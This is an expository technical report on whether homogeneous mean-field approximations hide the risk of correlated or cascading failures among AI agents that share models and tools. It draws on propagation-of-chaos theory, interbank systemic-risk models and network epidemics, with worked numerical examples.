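# Does a homogeneous mean-field approximation hide cascade risk among AI agents with uneven shared dependencies?

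## The question and the two simplifications behind it

A mean-field approximation describes a large population whose members influence one another. It replaces the many influences on each member with one average, which it treats as fixed and known. The idea comes from statistical physics, where the members are identical particles, and researchers have since applied it to epidemics, traffic, power grids and financial markets. AI agents are a newer candidate. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions on someone's behalf, such as editing code, moving money or calling other programs. Many agents depend on the same few models, tools and data sources, and an average may make their large joint failures look rarer than they are.

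### A fleet and its average

In this report, a fleet is a large set of AI agents in use at the same time, whoever runs them. Almost every agent sends its requests to a model hosted by a company and uses search services, payment interfaces, code libraries and databases that thousands of other agents also use. The dependency network is the record of which agents rely on which models, tools, data sources or other agents, and how heavily. A hub is an agent or resource that a large share of the others depend on.

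Tracking every agent separately quickly becomes infeasible. Carmona and Laurière (2026) point out in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If a hundred agents can each choose among ten actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Even a calculation limited to pairs of agents needs on the order of N² operations per time step for N agents, while one that uses a few averages needs on the order of N. For ten thousand agents, that is roughly ten thousand operations instead of a hundred million. Often nobody knows the full dependency network, either. A firm knows which model its own agents call, but it may not know what a rented tool relies on, and it knows even less about its competitors' agents.

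Carmona and Laurière list the assumptions behind this saving. The agents must be statistically alike, so that it does not matter which agent is which. No single agent may influence the others much. The population must also be large enough for a limit theorem to apply (it is called "propagation of chaos" and is explained in the next section). A fleet with a hub strains the assumption of weak influence.

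The concern is tail risk, the probability and size of rare, very large losses, rather than the average loss. A common measure of tail risk is expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5% of days. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses "systemic" for events with very large consequences, even improbable ones.

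### A hundred agents

Suppose a hundred agents each do 1% of an organisation's work, and each fails on 1% of days. In one arrangement, every agent has its own tool and the agents fail independently. In the other, all the agents call the same tool and all fail when it breaks. Both arrangements average one agent failure a day.

With separate tools, about 37% of days have no failures and another 37% have exactly one. Ten or more failures on the same day would happen about once in 36,000 years. With the shared tool, 99 days in 100 have no failures, and on the remaining day every agent fails. The record of an ordinary month is therefore misleading. The shared-tool fleet has a 74% chance of going thirty days without a failure, while the fleet with separate tools has about thirty small failures in the same period and looks worse.

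Expected shortfall brings out the difference. On the worst 5% of days, the agents with separate tools suffer about 3.4 failures on average. For the shared tool the sum is easy to do by hand: the worst five days in a hundred include one with a hundred failures and four with none, so the average is 20. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a monograph by two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, prove a general formula that gives the same answer. In a very large fleet, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

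M × p / (1 − τ) + μ,

where p is the probability of the shared event, M the harm it does to each agent, 1 − τ the worst share of cases (5% here) and μ the average harm from individual accidents. The formula holds when p is no larger than 1 − τ. With M = 1, p = 0.01 and μ = 0 it gives 0.2, or 20 agents in every hundred.

Fleet size does not appear in the formula. If the fleet grows to ten thousand agents with separate tools, it loses about 1.2% of its agents on the worst 5% of days, down from 3.4%. With one shared tool, it loses 20% on those days at either size.

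A breakdown of the shared tool is a common shock, meaning one event that hits many members at once without spreading between them. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which earlier failures cause later ones, as when one agent writes a false figure into a database and other agents read it and act on it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction between agents that fail simultaneously on the same input because they share a base model and agents that pull one another towards an error as they interact. The distinction also matters to insurers in practice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, sorts the ways claims could pile up into single points of failure, losses that a shared outside trigger causes in independent deployments, and failures that arise from interaction among agents.

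The remedies differ as well. Cutting the links between agents can stop a cascade, but it does not address a fault in a model that all of them call. Nagaraj and Lee note that the mechanism cannot be identified from totals alone, because a hidden common factor and a chain of failures can produce the same pattern in aggregate data.

### Evening out the network, and assuming independence

Criticism of "the mean-field assumption" often conflates two simplifications. One evens out the network, replacing an uneven pattern of dependence that has hubs with one in which every member counts the same. The other assumes independence, treating the members' failures as unrelated once the average is given. The standard textbook version, called the homogeneous mean field, makes both simplifications. It assumes that all members are alike and influence one another equally.

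The example of the hundred agents shows that the two simplifications are separate. If the failure rate stays at 1% but one agent does half of the organisation's work while the other 99 share the rest equally, the average loss is still 1% of the work per day.

| Shares of the work | Tools | Average daily loss | Chance of losing 10% or more in a day | Average loss on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
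| Equal | Separate | 1% | 1 in 13 million | 3.4% |
| One agent has half | Separate | 1% | 1 in 100 | 11.5% |
| Equal | One shared | 1% | 1 in 100 | 20% |
| One agent has half | One shared | 1% | 1 in 100 | 20% |

In a fleet with both a dominant agent and a shared tool, the correct estimate for the worst days is 20%. An analyst who uses the true shares of work but still treats failures as independent will raise the estimate only from 3.4% to 11.5%. If the fleet has a dominant agent but separate tools, an analyst who searches carefully for shared tools will find none. The estimate will then stay at 3.4%, against a true 11.5%, until the analyst accounts for the unequal shares.

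The study of epidemics on networks has kept the two apart for years, because it has a series of approximations that repair one and not the other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Unification of theoretical approaches for epidemic spreading on complex networks*, set them out in order of complexity. In the plainest, the infected share of the population, ρ, changes at the rate

−ρ + β × k × ρ × (1 − ρ),

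where k is the average number of contacts and β is the rate of transmission relative to the rate of recovery. The first term counts recoveries and the second counts new infections. An infection can persist only if β exceeds 1/k. A better version sorts the members by their number of contacts, and the threshold becomes the mean number of contacts divided by the mean of its square.

That change can lower the threshold substantially. Suppose nine tenths of a population have 2 contacts each and one tenth have 22. The average is 4, so the even description puts the threshold at 0.25. The uneven description also uses the mean of the squared numbers of contacts, which is 52, and puts the threshold at about 0.077. For any transmission rate between these two values, the even description predicts that the infection dies out, while the uneven one predicts that it persists. Wang and colleagues also report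 that unequal strengths of contact, unlike unequal numbers of contacts, raise the threshold.

Even models that keep every link in the network usually assume independence. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, states that the usual method sets the probability that two neighbours are both infected equal to the product of their separate probabilities. For two of the hundred agents that product is 1 in 10,000, but with a shared tool the true probability is 1 in 100.

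In epidemic models, the same assumption produces the opposite error. Wang and colleagues describe an "echo chamber" in the equations, where a member raises its neighbour's probability of infection and the neighbour's higher probability then raises the member's own, so the calculated risk is too high for both. Other methods reduce the error by blocking transmission back along the same link, or by tracking pairs of neighbours, which adds one equation per link to the one per member. Assuming independence can therefore understate how often members fail together or overstate how far a failure spreads, depending on where the dependence comes from.

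Carmona and Laurière make the opposite repair. They keep all agents alike but add common noise, random shocks that affect everyone. The average is then random, and the agents stay correlated however many there are. In the shared-tool fleet, for instance, either 0 or 100 agents fail. Large numbers make the result predictable once the state of the tool is known, but it is a mistake to replace both outcomes with their long-run average of 1. Nagaraj and Lee also model the common shock carefully, but their treatment of contagion assumes a random network in which all agents have similar numbers of links. They say that the exact point at which cascades begin to spread widely depends on the shape of the network.

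### Two intuitions about large numbers

Economists have long debated a version of this problem. If an economy consists of N independent sectors, its relative fluctuations should shrink in proportion to one over the square root of N, so an economy with a hundred times as many sectors should fluctuate a tenth as much. Real economies are more volatile than that. *May's Instability in Large Economies* (2019) reviews several explanations, including shocks that hit all sectors together, a very unequal distribution of firm sizes, and reliance on a few crucial suppliers. Shared shocks violate the assumption of independence, unequal firm sizes violate the assumption of evenness, and a crucial supplier can violate both because it is a hub whose customers suffer together.

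The argument from unequal sizes is the economist Xavier Gabaix's "granularity hypothesis". *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) explains that when a few firms are enormous, their individual accidents do not average out, because the effective number of independent contributors is small. The paper describes granularity as only part of the explanation, alongside financial amplification and network effects.

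Some experiments with AI agents support the use of averages. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked how an error spreads through teams of agents with different communication patterns, including stars, chains and meshes, and found that fitted mean-field curves closely followed the observed growth. But it compared those curves with the average course of the error, so the good fit is little evidence about the worst runs. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) went further by predicting outcomes from the behavior of a single agent. It measured how an agent responds to what its contacts do, put that response into a mean-field theory of cascades on networks, and correctly predicted whether posts would spread through a simulated social network and how many initial sharers were needed to start a cascade.

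The measurements in that work also show how an average can hide differences in behavior. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, while one that saw 20 of 100 shared it far more often, although the average influence was 20% in both cases. The prediction succeeded because the researchers measured agents in their actual surroundings instead of assuming that the fraction was enough to predict sharing.

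*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in simulated financial markets, argues that shared model behaviour makes part of the agents' combined actions impossible to diversify away. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) separately lists the dangers that agents with overlapping training data may converge on similar strategies and that critical functions may depend on a small number of cloud and model providers. The convergence could occur without any hub, whereas dependence on a few providers creates hubs directly.

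### What exactly could be misjudged

"Risk" here covers at least the average loss, the chance of a large loss, and the size of a cascade. An approximation can get one of these right and another badly wrong. The average loss was correct in every row of the table, but the chance of a large loss was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred thousand when the calculation ignored either the dominant agent or the shared tool. The size of a cascade differs from both because it depends on how failures spread after they begin.

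"The size of a cascade" can mean the reach of a large cascade or the average reach over all starting points. In Nagaraj and Lee's evenly linked random network, if each failure causes two more on average in the early stages, a large cascade reaches about 80% of the fleet. But a failure that starts at a random agent sets off a large cascade only about 80% of the time and otherwise dies out, so the expected reach over all starting points is about 64%. That average is misleading for planning because the actual reach is hardly ever near 64%.

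A homogeneous mean-field approximation could misjudge the average loss, the chance of a large loss or the size of a cascade in a fleet of AI agents. The question is which of these it gets wrong, whether its estimates are too low or too high, and how the errors depend on the dependency network and the way failures arise.

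## Propagation of chaos in a population of equals

Propagation of chaos is the theorem that justifies the mean-field approximation for large populations. "Chaos" here means statistical independence. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century theory of gases, in which James Clerk Maxwell and later Ludwig Boltzmann assumed that the velocities of two colliding molecules are independent. But collisions create correlations, so it was unclear why the assumption should stay true as a gas evolved.

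In the 1950s the mathematician Mark Kac turned the assumption into a provable property. Under his definition, reproduced in *Random many-particle systems* (2011), a sequence of ever larger populations is chaotic if the joint distribution of any fixed number k of members approaches the product of k single-member distributions. "Propagation" means that when members start out independent, their independence carries forward in time in a very large population, as *Optimal vaccination policy to prevent endemicity* explains.

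Kac proved this for a simplified gas. Henry McKean then applied the idea to members that move continuously under random noise, and Alain-Sol Sznitman introduced a short proof by "coupling" that mathematicians still use widely, according to Lacker (2021), *Hierarchies, entropy, and quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field diffusions*.

### The standard system and its limit

Chong and Klüppelberg (2015), in *Partial mean field limits in heterogeneous networks*, write down the simplest case. Each of N members has a state Xᵢ, a single number such as the reserves of a bank. Over a short time dt the state changes by

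dXᵢ = (average of the other N − 1 states − Xᵢ) dt + dBᵢ.

The first term pulls the member towards the average of the others. In the second, Bᵢ is the member's own Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The starting states are independent and have the same distribution. One member can affect another only through its 1/(N − 1) share of the average.

The limit equation replaces the average by its expected value m(t):

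dYᵢ = (m(t) − Yᵢ) dt + dBᵢ, where m(t) is the expected value of Yᵢ at time t.

The members no longer influence one another, so solving the equation for one member solves it for all. The equation is unusual because it contains a property of its own solution, since m determines how Y moves and Y determines m. Mathematicians call such equations McKean–Vlasov equations. Here the expected pull is m − m = 0, so m stays at the mean of the starting distribution, and each member fluctuates around it. In Lacker's more general version, a member can respond to the others in more complicated ways, and the limit equation then contains the whole distribution of states, not only its mean.

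### The coupling proof

The coupling in the proof pairs each of the N real members with an imaginary one that has the same starting state and the same noise but follows the limit equation.

When one equation is subtracted from the other, the noise cancels. The gap between a real member and its counterpart, Dᵢ = Xᵢ − Yᵢ, then changes at the rate

(average of the other X's − m) − Dᵢ.

The next step adds and subtracts the average of the other Y's, which splits the bracket into two parts:

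- The average of the other members' gaps. Since the members are interchangeable, this is typically no larger than the member's own gap.
- The difference between the average of the other Y's and m. The Y's are independent, so this is an ordinary sampling error. Its typical size is at most s/√(N − 1), where s is the largest standard deviation that one Y has during the period.

The gap therefore starts at zero, receives a contribution of order 1/√N at every moment, and can amplify itself only at a limited rate. If g is its root-mean-square size, g grows no faster than 2g + s/√(N − 1). By time T it is at most

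s/√(N − 1) × (e²ᵀ − 1)/2.

Chong and Klüppelberg state the general result as C(T)/√N, where the constant C(T) depends on the time span T but not on the number of members N. Since the Y's are exactly independent and each X stays close to its own Y, the X's in any small group are nearly independent.

The method works for systems with jumps. *Propagation of chaos and moderate interaction for a piecewise deterministic system* (2019) applies it to particles that change direction at random moments. The proof also couples the jump times, and at each jump the expected gap is at most the previous average gap plus an error that vanishes as N grows.

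### How many members are nearly independent

For decades, the known bounds on the error were too pessimistic. One standard measure of the error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two descriptions in the probability of any event. Earlier methods gave a bound of order √(k/n) for k members out of n, and Lacker reports a widespread belief that this could not be improved. Lacker proved a bound of order k/n. For 10 members out of 10,000, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from about 3% to 0.1%. The proof compares k members with k + 1 members directly, whereas earlier work derived the result for k members from an estimate for the entire population. A solvable example shows that the new rate is the best possible.

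Even the sharper bound is of limited use for rare events, because it limits the absolute error. For two agents out of a hundred, k/n is 2%. If their chance of failing together is 1 in 10,000, the bound is 200 times as large as that probability.

The bound also requires k to be small relative to n. The corresponding estimate for the whole population, which Lacker measures by relative entropy (another distance between distributions), stays at a constant size as n grows. A system-wide failure involves the whole population, so the near-independence of any few members does not determine how likely it is.

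Guarantees for populations of learning agents are similarly limited. Carmona and Laurière cite a result for N agents with finitely many states and actions and no shared noise, in which the mean-field estimate of a policy's expected value has an error of order 1/√N. But the expected value does not determine how bad the worst outcomes are.

### Which conclusion needs which assumption

Besides independent starting states, the proof assumes that members are interchangeable, each member's influence on any other is of order 1/N, noise is independent across members, each member responds smoothly to the others, and the time span is fixed.

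Near-independence depends on each member having little influence on the others and on the noise being independent across members. If one member kept a tenth of the weight in everyone's average as N grew, its random fluctuations would never average out, and the others would remain correlated through it. Noise shared by all members would also keep them correlated.

Interchangeability allows a single equation to describe every member of the population, but it matters less for independence. In *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for Non-Exchangeable Diffusions via First-Passage Percolation*, Lacker, Yeung and Zhou (2024) approximate members with unequal influences by independent ones that may each follow a different equation. The approximation works as long as no single influence is too strong.

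A smooth response means that a small change in the others' states causes at most a proportionate change in a member's movement. Sznitman's argument uses this to limit how quickly the gap amplifies itself. The theorem can hold without smoothness, since Lacker's proof also covers some bounded responses that jump. Thresholds at which one failure directly damages everyone else are harder to handle and can produce the mass defaults described at the end of this section.

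C(T) can grow exponentially with the time span T. In the bound above, the factor (e²ᵀ − 1)/2 is about 3 for T = 1 and about 11,000 for T = 5, so keeping the same guarantee over the longer period would require a population roughly 12 million times as large. The true gap in this example is far smaller than the bound. Mathematicians have found bounds that hold for all time for some systems, but not for a population that can settle in either of two states, as the second model below illustrates.

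### A tail in a model of equal banks

Fouque and Sun (2013), in *Systemic Risk Illustrated*, proposed a model of lending between banks in which one can calculate the chance of a collective failure exactly. Carmona, Fouque and Sun (2013), in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk*, restate it. The logarithm of each bank's reserves starts at zero and follows

dXᵢ = a × (average of all banks − Xᵢ) dt + σ dWᵢ,

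where a is the rate of borrowing and lending, σ the strength of the noise, and Wᵢ a separate Brownian motion for each bank. A bank defaults if its Xᵢ falls to a level η, below zero, before time T.

Lending only moves reserves around. Whatever one bank gains, others lose, so the lending terms cancel in the average. The average of all banks is then simply the average of N independent noises, a Brownian motion of strength σ/√N. The chance that a Brownian motion reaches a level by time T is twice the chance that it lies beyond that level at time T. The probability that the average falls to η is therefore

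2Φ(η√N / (σ√T)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The lending rate a does not appear. With η = −0.7 and σ = T = 1, the probability is about 2.7% for 10 banks, 1 in 8,000 for 30 banks and 3 in a trillion for 100 banks.

Lending does change what happens to individual banks. Carmona and colleagues simulated ten banks 10,000 times. Without lending, each bank defaults in about half the simulations, and the number of defaults is spread almost symmetrically around five. With a lending rate of a = 10, and even more with a = 100, most simulations have no defaults, but in a small share of them almost every bank defaults. Fouque (2013), in slides also titled *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk*, describes this flocking as "everybody follows everybody".

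In the limit of extremely fast lending, all ten banks move as one. This lowers the average number of defaults from 4.8 to 0.27 but raises the probability that all ten default almost fortyfold, from 0.07% to 2.7%.

The mean-field limit gives this event probability zero. As N grows, the average of the noises tends to zero, and each bank becomes an independent process that fluctuates around zero. The average in the limit equation therefore never moves, so it cannot reach −0.7.

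The explicit solution that Carmona and colleagues give also shows how the error arises. The difference between a bank's true path and its path in the limit equation is identical for all N banks. With a = 10 and σ = T = 1, its standard deviation at the end of the period is about 0.9/√N. This error is small for any one bank in a large system, but it does not cancel when the banks are added up, because it has the same direction for all of them.

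The same solution shows that the population size needed for an accurate approximation depends on how strongly the members interact. With a = 10, the correlation between two banks at time T is 0.66 in a system of 10 banks, 0.16 in a system of 100 and 0.002 in a system of 10,000. With a = 100, the correlation in a system of 100 banks is 0.67. The theorem holds in both cases because the correlation vanishes as N grows with a held fixed, but the faster lending requires a much larger population.

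The coupling bound doesn't give the tail probability either. If we know only that the variance of the average is σ²T/N, the standard inequality puts the chance of reaching −0.7 at no more than about 2% for 100 banks, while the true probability is about 3 in a trillion. An error of order 1/√N is compatible with a tail probability that shrinks exponentially in N or far more slowly, so finding the rate takes a separate calculation. Here, once there are many banks, each additional one reduces the probability by about 22%.

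At these settings, a large fleet of equal agents with independent noise, say ten thousand, would almost never drift into failure together, whereas the shared tool in the earlier example disabled every agent on 1% of days at any fleet size. The model also leaves out cascades, because a bank that reaches the default level keeps borrowing and lending, so its default harms nobody. It also treats all banks equally, although *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* (2020) notes that a realistic model should treat banks that are "too big to fail" differently.

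### A population with two stable states

In the lending model nothing holds the average in place. Garnier, Papanicolaou and Yang (2012), in *Large Deviations for a Mean Field Model of Systemic Risk*, study members that have a normal state at −1 and a failed state at +1:

dxⱼ = −h(xⱼ³ − xⱼ) dt + θ(x̄ − xⱼ) dt + σ dwⱼ.

The first term, of strength h, pushes a member towards whichever of the two states is nearer. The second, of strength θ, pulls it towards the average x̄; the authors call θ "cooperation". The third is independent noise.

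If the noise is strong, members switch separately between the normal and failed states, and about half of them are in the failed state at any time. If σ² is below roughly 2θ/3 (for small h), the members stay together, and the population as a whole has a normal state and a failed one. In the limit equation, a population that starts in its normal state stays there forever. A finite population eventually crosses to the failed state, because its members' noise does not cancel perfectly.

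Garnier and colleagues calculate the probability of that transition with large-deviation theory, which describes how quickly unlikely outcomes become less probable as a population grows. A theorem by Donald Dawson and Jürgen Gärtner assigns a number, called the action, to every path the population could take. The action reflects how hard, and for how long, an additional force would have to push to keep the population on that path. The probability of a transition is approximately e^(−NA), where N is the population size and A is the lowest action of any path that leads to failure.

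For small h, the cheapest course carries the average from the normal to the failed state at constant speed. If these states lie at −ξ and +ξ, the probability of a transition over a period T is approximately

exp(−2Nξ² / (σ²T)), with ξ² ≈ 1 − 3σ²/(2θ).

A single member that stays near the normal state has a variance of about σ²/(2θ). If shocks grow stronger, it can bring this variance back to the usual level by increasing its own stability h or its cooperation θ. Garnier and colleagues argue that members will tend to cooperate more because it is cheaper. If σ² and θ both double, each member's variance stays the same, so every member appears as safe as before. But σ² also appears on its own in the formula for the whole system, where the larger θ does not offset it.

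The table applies the formula to 100 members and T = 10. The probabilities are rough because they omit any factors outside the exponential.

| Noise σ² | Cooperation θ | Variance of one member | Chance of a system-wide transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 in 55 |

When noise and cooperation double together, individual risk stays the same and systemic risk rises about a thousandfold. Garnier and colleagues write that more cooperation can raise systemic risk, but the two cases with σ² = 2 show that, for a given level of noise, more cooperation makes both the members and the system safer. Systemic risk rises when members use the protection of cooperation to take on more outside risk and judge the result by their own stability.

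Garnier and colleagues also let the strength of cooperation, θ, vary from member to member. In their simulations, a varied population was less stable than a uniform one with the same average θ and switched between its two states more often. Their formula for the critical noise level suggests that the effect can be large. If every member has θ = 10, the two collective states exist only if σ² is below about 6.7. If half the members have θ = 2 and half have θ = 18, the limit is about 1.5. An analyst who used the average θ would think the normal state was stable at noise levels where it no longer exists.

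### Sudden mass defaults

In the two models above, one member's failure does not directly damage the others. *Dynamic Default Contagion in Heterogeneous Interbank Systems* (2020) distinguishes models of flocking from mean-field models of default contagion, in which a failure directly damages other members.

Contagion alone need not cause sudden changes. In Ichiba, Ludkovski and Sarantsev (2018), *Dynamic Contagion in a Banking System with Births and Defaults*, each bank defaults at a random time, which tends to be sooner if its reserves are low, and every default reduces the other banks' reserves by a random fraction. As the number of banks grows, these separate losses become a steady downward drift in reserves, and the dependence between any two banks vanishes.

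The outcome can be very different if a bank defaults as soon as its reserves reach zero. Hambly, Ledger and Søjmark, and separately Nadtochiy and Shkolnikov, studied mean-field limits of this kind. In the basic version, all banks are alike, their noise is independent, and defaults so far have reduced each bank's reserves by α times the share of banks that have defaulted. New defaults lower the reserves of all remaining banks, which can push more of them to zero at the same instant. If enough banks are close to zero, a sizeable share of them defaults at once.

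Strong contagion makes such a jump unavoidable. Suppose the banks start with average reserves m, defaults arrive smoothly, and every bank eventually fails. On average, half of the banks have already failed when a given bank defaults, so contagion has reduced its reserves by an average of α/2. Noise adds nothing to reserves on average, so this average loss cannot exceed m. If α is greater than 2m, the defaults cannot arrive smoothly, and some share of the banks must fail together. This mass default occurs in the limit equation itself, without a hub or a common shock, and adding more banks does not make it rarer.

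## Populations in which a few members influence many

In the models so far, every member has the same small influence on every other member. In many real populations, influence is less even. For example, thousands of agents may read from one database, while most databases have only a few readers. Mathematicians describe such a population with an interaction matrix, a table whose entry (i, j) is the strength of member j's influence on member i.

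### Rows, columns and the largest entry

Row i of the table sums to the total influence member i receives, and column j sums to the total influence member j exerts. The largest entry is the strongest tie between any two members. In an equal population of n members, each member gives every other a weight of 1/(n − 1), so every row and column sums to 1 and the largest entry shrinks towards zero as n grows.

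Row sums can stay equal while column sums become very uneven. Suppose 10,000 followers each move towards the average of the same five hubs, and each hub moves towards the average of the other four. Every row still adds up to 1, so no member receives more influence than in an equal population. But each hub's column adds up to about 2,000, because 10,000 followers each give it a weight of 0.2.

| Population of 10,005 | Row sums | Largest entry | Largest column sum |
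|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows everyone equally | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Everyone follows 1,000 others, who follow back | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10,000 members follow five hubs | 1 | 0.25 | 2,001 |

A list of everything one agent depends on does not show which other agents share those dependencies. To identify them all, an operator would also need the dependency lists for everyone else's agents.

### Uneven networks with an ordinary limit

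Lacker and colleagues study n members whose starting states and noise are independent. The state of member i changes by

dXᵢ = (b₀(Xᵢ) + sum over j of ξᵢⱼ × b(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)) dt + σ dBᵢ.

Here b₀ is the movement that a member would make alone, b is the effect of one member on another, and ξᵢⱼ is the entry (i, j) of the interaction matrix. The comparison uses n imaginary members that have the same matrix but respond to the expected effect of every other member instead of its actual state. The imaginary members are independent of one another, but their network is still uneven.

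Let δ be the largest entry. For any k members, the relative entropy between their true joint distribution and the independent one is at most a constant times

(δk + 1) × (δk)².

As long as k is at most of order 1/δ, the first factor stays bounded, so the departure from independence is at most a constant times (δk)². The constant depends on the time span and on the functions b₀ and b, and the result requires a fixed upper limit on the row sums. A standard inequality then shows that the probabilities of any event under the two descriptions differ by at most a multiple of δk. In an equal population δ is 1/(n − 1), which recovers the k/n rate from the previous section. If everyone follows 1,000 others, any ten members are independent to within about 1%, ignoring constants, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million.

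When all row sums equal 1, the imaginary members also follow the same equation as in an equal population. If all members have the same distribution, the weights do not change the weighted average of their expected effects. The homogeneous limit is correct both for a member that averages over 1,000 contacts and for one that averages over 100,000. An uneven network therefore does not by itself invalidate the homogeneous approximation.

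This differs from the epidemic example in the first section, where unequal numbers of contacts made it easier for an infection to persist because exposures add up. A member with 22 contacts receives eleven times as much exposure as a member with 2, so the row sums are unequal. In the averaging model, each extra contact reduces the weight of the others. An agent that takes a vote among its sources resembles the averaging model, while an agent that stops working when any one of its tools fails resembles the epidemic.

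The limit fails if a tie stays strong as the population grows. Two members with a tie of 0.25 remain correlated in a population of any size. Correlation also persists when every member follows a small fixed number of others, say five, because each tie then has a strength of 0.2. Lacker and colleagues note that in such sparse networks the usual limit equation does not follow even when row sums are equal.

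Their proof also shows how two members become dependent without any tie between them. It tracks a set that starts with the members of interest and grows as outsiders join at a rate proportional to their influence on the set, like an infection spreading backwards along the lines of influence. At each moment, the proof totals each member's ties to the rest of the set and sums the squares of those totals. The expected value of this sum, accumulated over time, limits how dependent the original members can be.

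A set of two followers of the five hubs has no internal ties at first, so the measure is zero. As soon as one hub joins, each follower has a tie of 0.2 inside the set, and the measure rises to 0.08. In an equal population of the same size, outsiders join just as quickly, but the first to join raises the measure only to about one ten-millionth.

The bound also depends on which members are chosen. When everyone has 1,000 contacts, it is about 60 times as large for 30 members who all know one another and share their other contacts as for 30 members who don't know one another and have no contacts in common. Agents from one company that use the same internal tools are more like the close-knit group.

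A typical group can also look far more independent than the worst one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 members each have one tie of strength 0.5, and no other tie exceeds 0.001. For the worst pair, the formula above gives 2, which guarantees nothing. Lacker and colleagues also bound the average over all groups of k members by a constant times

(δk + 1) × (k²/n) × (sum of the squares of each member's strongest tie),

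provided that the column sums stay bounded. For pairs this gives about 0.02, a hundred times less. An analyst who tested randomly chosen pairs of agents would probably never draw a tightly linked one, since there are at most a hundred among some fifty million pairs.

### Fluctuations of the whole population

Near-independence within small groups does not determine how much the population average fluctuates. In *Universal Central Limit Theorem for Non-Exchangeable Interacting Diffusions*, Shkolnikov and Yeung (2026) give conditions under which an uneven population has the same fluctuations as an equal one. They prove that, under these conditions, the difference between the actual distribution of states and its limit, multiplied by √n, approaches the same Gaussian random field in both cases.

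The conditions here are stricter than those for small groups. It is enough that every row sums to 1, the column sums meet two requirements described below, and the largest entry shrinks faster than 1/√n. If everyone follows m others, who follow back, the last condition requires m to grow faster than √n, which is 1,000 in a population of a million. For the independence of a few members, any growth in m is enough.

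The 1/√n threshold is sharp in a model where members sit on a ring and influence one another less the further apart they are. If influence falls in proportion to distance^(−0.75), the largest entry and the population's deviation from its limit are both of order n^(−1/4), compared with a deviation of order n^(−1/2) in an equal population. For 10,000 members, the deviation is roughly 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. The larger deviation is also systematic, because after rescaling it approaches a fixed quantity instead of a random one.

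A hub violates the conditions on the column sums, which measure each member's total influence. Shkolnikov and Yeung require that no column sum grow without limit and that the average of the squared column sums be at most 1 in the limit. If every row adds up to 1, the column sums average exactly 1, so the second condition holds only if nearly all members exert nearly equal influence. With five hubs and 10,000 followers, the average of the squares is about 2,000, which is the population of 10,005 divided by the number of hubs.

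When a population violates the condition, the theorem no longer guarantees Gaussian fluctuations, but they may still be Gaussian. Shkolnikov and Yeung mention a model in which each member follows the average of those who arrived before it. The first arrival influences everyone else, and its column sum grows with the logarithm of the population, reaching about 9.8 for 10,000 members. Their theorem does not cover this model, but other mathematicians have shown separately that its fluctuations are Gaussian.

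Ying (2026), in *Second-Order Steady-State Approximation of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models*, allows every agent to have its own parameters. Each agent has a finite number of possible states and responds to the others only through a weighted average. If the system is stable and the weights are bounded, the mean-field estimate of a smooth function of that average has a long-run error of order 1/M for M agents. Ying also derives an explicit correction that removes the leading part of the error. Because bounded weights limit each agent's share of the average to at most a constant multiple of 1/M, the theorem does not cover a hub whose share stays fixed as M grows.

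Ying also warns that dependence among agents can keep the share in each state from settling near its expected value, even when the probabilities for individual agents are accurate. This can happen with the hundred agents that share one tool.

### A core of a few banks

Lending between banks often has a small core and a large periphery. Studies of Austria, Brazil, Germany and the US Fedwire payment system found a few large, highly connected banks that act as intermediaries for many smaller ones. Kley, Klüppelberg and Reichel (2014), in *Systemic risk through contagion in a core-periphery structured banking network*, build a mean-field model with this structure. Each bank has a number ρ that describes its financial robustness. For a core bank i and a periphery bank k, it changes by

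dρᵢ = θ_C × ((1 − ε) × average of the other core banks + ε × average of the periphery − ρᵢ) dt + σ_C dLᵢ,

dρₖ = θ_P × (average of the core − ρₖ) dt + σ_P dLₖ.

The noise terms L are independent and may include jumps. θ_C and θ_P measure how strongly core and periphery banks, respectively, depend on lending to other banks, and ε is the share of the core's lending that goes to the periphery.

In the limit equations, each average becomes an expected value and all the banks are independent. Kley and colleagues prove that the expected gap between a bank and its counterpart in the limit is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of core banks. The proof uses the coupling argument from the previous section, with two sampling errors instead of one. The error from the core average is on the order of one over the square root of the number of core banks, and adding periphery banks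 does not reduce it. A system with five core banks would need twenty to halve the bound.

Another simulation has 5 core and 50 periphery banks, all with a starting robustness of 1. A core bank's column sums to 10.42 and a periphery bank's to 0.058, with θ_C = 1 and ε = 0.58, the latter taken from German data. Noise in the periphery has increased from σ_P = 0.2 to 0.5, and periphery banks can respond by lending more to the core, which raises θ_P. In the shock scenario, every core bank loses 0.3 at time 0.9.

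| Dependence on the core, θ_P | Spread of a periphery bank at time 1, no shock | Periphery average at time 1, after shock | Periphery average at time 2 | Core average at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The averages come from 100 runs, so a difference as large as that between 0.96 and 0.72 is not due to chance. At θ_P = 10, a periphery bank's spread returns to 0.14, its level before the noise increased, and the bank looks as safe as it did then, but it now takes on the core's losses much faster. In the tenth of a time unit between the shock and time 1, the periphery closes about 1 − e^(−θ_P/10) of its gap to the core, which is 10% for θ_P = 1 and 92% for θ_P = 25.

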